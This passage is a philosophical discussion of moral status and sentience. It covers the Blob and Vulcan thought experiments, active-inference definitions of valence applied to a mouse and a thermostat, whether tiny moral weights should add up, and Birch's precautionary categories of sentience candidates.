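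A better case is Smithies's Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has conscious sensations and thoughts but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Moving a red object into its view wouldn't benefit it, and it is hard to think of anything that would. Smithies explains this with the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must connect with something they would find attractive. He adds that only feelings of pleasure or displeasure can make a desire a reason to act, so he excludes Vulcans too. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan's belief that science is important gives it a reason to do science. He also points out that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and think each can occur without the other.

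Chalmers is less sure about a blob that has only simple sensations. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. The philosopher Luke Roelofs takes a position between those of Chalmers and Smithies, holding that moral status depends on conscious experience that motivates action. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) adds that a Vulcan's life might contain nothing good or bad in itself, but that this lack might be bad for the Vulcan. We would then have a strong reason to give the Vulcan the capacity for feeling.

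Vulcans have a more persuasive claim to moral status than the Blob, largely because they have projects that someone could thwart. This suggests that experience alone does little to support such a claim, and that a measure of experience could rank systems' moral status in the wrong order. The Blob might have rich perceptions and a high Φ, yet have less at stake than a mouse with a lower Φ. The problem is probably smaller for actual animals, since Chalmers thinks most or all conscious animals have some pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

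*Ethics without sentience* makes the more radical objection that if the mind is entirely physical, felt experience probably has no special moral importance, and ethics should do without it. This is hard to accept for agony, which seems bad because of how it feels. But someone who thinks experience is just one more physical process needs to explain why it matters so much more than the others.

### Valence as changing confidence

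If valence matters morally, a dynamical scale needs some way to detect it. Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, propose a model in which valence depends on how an agent's confidence in its own plans changes. The agent gives each plan a probability, which it revises as evidence comes in. Each plan also has an expected free energy, and lower is better. In simplified form, the agent calculates a quantity called affective charge:

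$$A = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,E_k$$

Here p is the probability of plan k before the evidence, q is its probability afterwards, and E is its expected free energy. For example, a mouse in a dark tunnel may be unsure whether it is heading towards its nest (1 bit) or away from it (3 bits). If it is at first 60% confident that it is heading home, the average expected free energy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 bits. If the smell of the nest then raises its confidence to 90%, the average falls to 1.2 bits and the charge is +0.6. If an unfamiliar smell instead lowers its confidence to 20%, the average rises to 2.6 bits and the charge is −0.8.

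A higher level of the model uses the charge as evidence about whether things are going well or badly. When they are going badly, the agent gives expected free energy less weight in choosing what to do, so it can stop relying on an outdated plan sooner. According to *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), this helped a simulated agent in a task where the option that had been giving rewards stopped doing so.

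*Born to act* cites experimental and modelling evidence that brief bursts of dopamine track these changes in confidence. But Tomasik points out that once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, its dopamine spikes at the signal, although we know from our own experience that the main pleasure comes from eating. The charge may therefore be closer to wanting or learning than to liking.

A simple heating controller could satisfy the model. It would choose between a heat pump and an electric heater, keep a probability for each plan, calculate the charge, and store one more number for how far to rely on its plans. A programmer could write this in an afternoon. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) builds a similar quantity into a simulated driver, where valence is roughly the value of how things are going minus the value the driver expected. Tomasik describes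 an even simpler program, which he wouldn't call conscious to any appreciable degree. It checks a variable called "mood" and outputs either "smile" or "cry".

An older definition is easier still to meet. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. They also distinguish emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. To apply this to the heating loop, give it a fixed expectation of 20 °C and a typical error of 1 °C. Apart from a constant, its free energy is then half the square of the gap between the strip's reading and 20 °C:

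| Minute | Strip (°C) | Free energy | Emotion under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5 | 1.125 | Happiness (falling, but more slowly) |
| 6 | 19.0 | 0.500 | Happiness |
| 7 | 19.5 | 0.125 | Happiness |
| 8 | 20.0 | 0.000 | Disappointment (turning from falling to rising) |
| 9 | 20.5 | 0.125 | Fear (rising faster and faster) |
| 10 | 21.0 | 0.500 | Fear |

Joffily and Coricelli could reject this application because they have in mind biological agents with layered models of the world. But in their account the emotions come from the shape of the curve, and a thermostat can produce the same shape.

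Defining valence by change also gives an odd result for constant pain. Joffily and Coricelli count a state as neutral when free energy is steady, however high it is, yet a toothache that stays equally bad for hours is still unpleasant. A defender could reply that the pain keeps disrupting whatever the sufferer tries to do, so free energy never becomes steady. That may be true of toothache, but the reply works only if it is true of every constant pain.

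Researchers haven't agreed on one definition. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) lists several earlier ones, including inference about the state of the body, and adds its own, which concerns threats to an agent's model of itself. *Consciousness in active inference* ties experience itself to an agent's evaluation of how well its model fits the world, over many levels and timescales. This would exclude a thermostat, but someone would have to decide how many levels are enough.

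These formulas are more plausible as accounts of what valence does in creatures that already feel than as tests for whether something feels. If so, a positive charge may be evidence that a mouse feels good, but it is not evidence that a thermostat feels anything.

### A million thermostats and one mouse

Treating the scale as a ratio scale of moral weight, despite these problems, could easily produce totals that are wrong by a factor of a thousand. If a thermostat scores a millionth as much as a mouse, a billion thermostats matter as much as a thousand mice. If it scores a billionth as much, they matter as much as one mouse. No experiment could tell us which of these scores is right.

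Tomasik defends small weights of this kind for programs that learn from rewards rather than thermostats. He argues that sentience comes in degrees, comparing it to a symphony that doesn't stop when one instrument drops out. He also argues that these programs carry out a simplified version of learning in animals, and that such learning is relevant to an agent's welfare. He concludes that today's programs have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". They aren't a top priority for him, but they could become more important as people run more of them.

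A thermostat doesn't learn from rewards, so it lacks the operations that his argument relies on. But if no single missing operation rules out sentience, it is unclear why being unable to learn should. So on his reasoning, thermostats have at least some chance of having a tiny moral weight.

He adds that people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing should still accept some chance that the programs have experiences that matter. Chalmers reasons similarly about choosing between saving one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. He is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of the chicken.

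A small moral weight and a small chance of a large one can give the same expected moral weight, but the situations differ. If every thermostat certainly has a millionth of a mouse's moral weight, a million thermostats matter as much as one mouse. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that thermostats matter as much as mice, a million thermostats matter as much as a million mice in that unlikely case and not at all otherwise. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities can ignore the thermostats in the second case but not in the first.

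There are several ways to avoid the sum:

| Reply | Effect on a million thermostats | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems below a threshold have no moral weight | They add up to zero | Two almost identical systems could fall on either side of the threshold |
| The scale gives only an order | They have no total | It can't tell us how many mice to save instead of one human |
| All sentient beings have equal status | They count for nothing if thermostats aren't sentient, and as much as a million mice if they are | It makes the boundary of sentience extremely important |

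The second reply is the strongest, because nobody has shown that any of these measures is a ratio scale of sentience. If thermostats, mice and humans are ranked 1, 2 and 3, adding the ranks makes three thermostats equal one human. Ranking them 1, 50 and 51 preserves the same order but makes fifty-one thermostats equal one human, so the totals are meaningless.

Equal moral status does not by itself prevent small interests from adding up across individuals. It usually means that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. Each tiny discomfort would then count only a little, but a million of them could still add up to something serious. Ruling this out also requires refusing to add interests across individuals. Godfrey-Smith describes a family of views that instead consider each individual's good separately, and he acknowledges that these views still need an account of how to settle conflicts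 between individuals.

### Intense feeling and intelligence

Most of the measures in this debate increase with the complexity of a system's processing. Someone who wants to prevent suffering also needs to know how bad an animal's worst experiences can be, and that may have little to do with complexity. Birch warns that sentience, intelligence and brain size do not always go together in animals. He thinks that evidence of sentience, rather than of intelligence or brain size, should determine how we protect animals' welfare.

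Current work on comparing welfare across species therefore separates whether an animal can feel anything good or bad, how intense its feelings can become, and how finely it distinguishes levels of feeling. An animal with only three levels of pain, the highest of which is agony, could suffer more than one that distinguishes a hundred levels, all of them mild, even though the second animal has the more sophisticated system.

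Evolution doesn't settle which animals can feel intense pain. Imagine two animals that are alike except that starvation is agonising for one and mildly unpleasant for the other. If the mild feeling is enough to make an animal put food first, both will eat before they starve. The agony then gives no advantage, and natural selection might remove it if it used extra energy or interfered with other behaviour. If it did neither, it could persist by chance. So simple animals might have only faint feelings because they need nothing stronger, or they might have feelings much stronger than they need.

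Intelligence can reduce or increase suffering. A person at the dentist knows the pain will end soon, while a mouse in a trap presumably doesn't know when its pain will end. But a person can also dread the appointment for weeks.

The choice of measure can greatly change how much a human counts relative to a mouse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a human plans a hundred times as far ahead as a mouse, and that their worst pains are 10 for the human and 8 for the mouse on a common scale. One human would then count as much as a hundred mice if we weighted them by planning, but only as much as 1.25 mice if we weighted them by worst pain. Measures of planning or self-knowledge are poor guides to how much an injury hurts, though they might be relevant to other moral questions, such as whether we should respect someone's choices.

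### Precautions instead of weights

Birch offers a way to protect animals and people without measuring how sentient they are. One of his examples is Kate Bainbridge, who developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening it had been to have suction through her mouth, and how she had held her breath to try to escape the pain. Her carers needed to take seriously the possibility that she could suffer, and they didn't need a score for her level of consciousness to do that.

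Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. A system is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

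| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | Adult mice and all other adult vertebrates; octopuses; crabs and lobsters; adult insects |
| Investigation priority | Spiders; snails; nematode worms; insect larvae |

A thermostat presumably falls into neither category, since no body of evidence suggests that it might feel pleasure or pain. The categories depend on evidence, so a mouse and a human can both be candidates without anyone deciding how much more sentient the human is.

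Being a candidate doesn't give an animal a fixed moral weight either. It means people who might cause it to suffer must consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch wants citizens' panels to help decide this by asking whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. He suggests, for example, that it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming and the boiling of live crabs and lobsters without stunning them first. Milford and colleagues argue for similar caution about future versions of the Pong-playing neurons.

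Choosing precautions still requires some comparison. A panel that weighs the cost of stunning lobsters against the harm of boiling them alive needs some estimate of how bad that harm might be. The estimate can be very rough, because stunning costs so little that it could be worthwhile whether a lobster's pain is a tenth or a hundredth as bad as a human's would be. Harder cases, such as painful experiments on mice that might lead to a treatment for a human disease, need a more precise comparison, which the framework doesn't supply.

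Godfrey-Smith questions the principle that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration. He points out that organisms can pursue their own good without feeling anything. In one experiment, evening primroses produced sweeter nectar within three minutes of being exposed to a recording of a flying bee, probably to attract pollinators. He thinks plants lack experience. Even so, pollination is good for the primrose, whereas a thermostat has no good of its own to pursue.

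Godfrey-Smith considers the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum, who base our duties to animals on the fact that animals pursue their own good, but restrict those duties to sentient animals. If that pursuit is what matters, the restriction needs further justification, because plants pursue their own good too. Godfrey-Smith still thinks that without sentience, pursuing one's own good doesn't matter morally. But he thinks that among sentient beings it can matter in ways that pleasure and pain don't explain. For instance, we have reason to respect people's choices even when overruling those choices would make them happier.

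He also accepts the philosopher Selim Berker's suggestion that the more clearly sentient a being is, the more its interests are worth considering. This fits his view that sentience has no sharp beginning. But clearer evidence of sentience doesn't mean stronger feeling, since a patient like Bainbridge may show few outward signs of experience and still be in as much pain as anyone.

On his view, scientists discover which beings are sentient, but people decide how far moral consideration extends, for better or worse reasons. He expects researchers to divide what we now call sentience into several properties, as biologists did with life. Different properties could then call for different kinds of consideration, such as pain relief for beings that can suffer and respect for the choices of beings that can make them.
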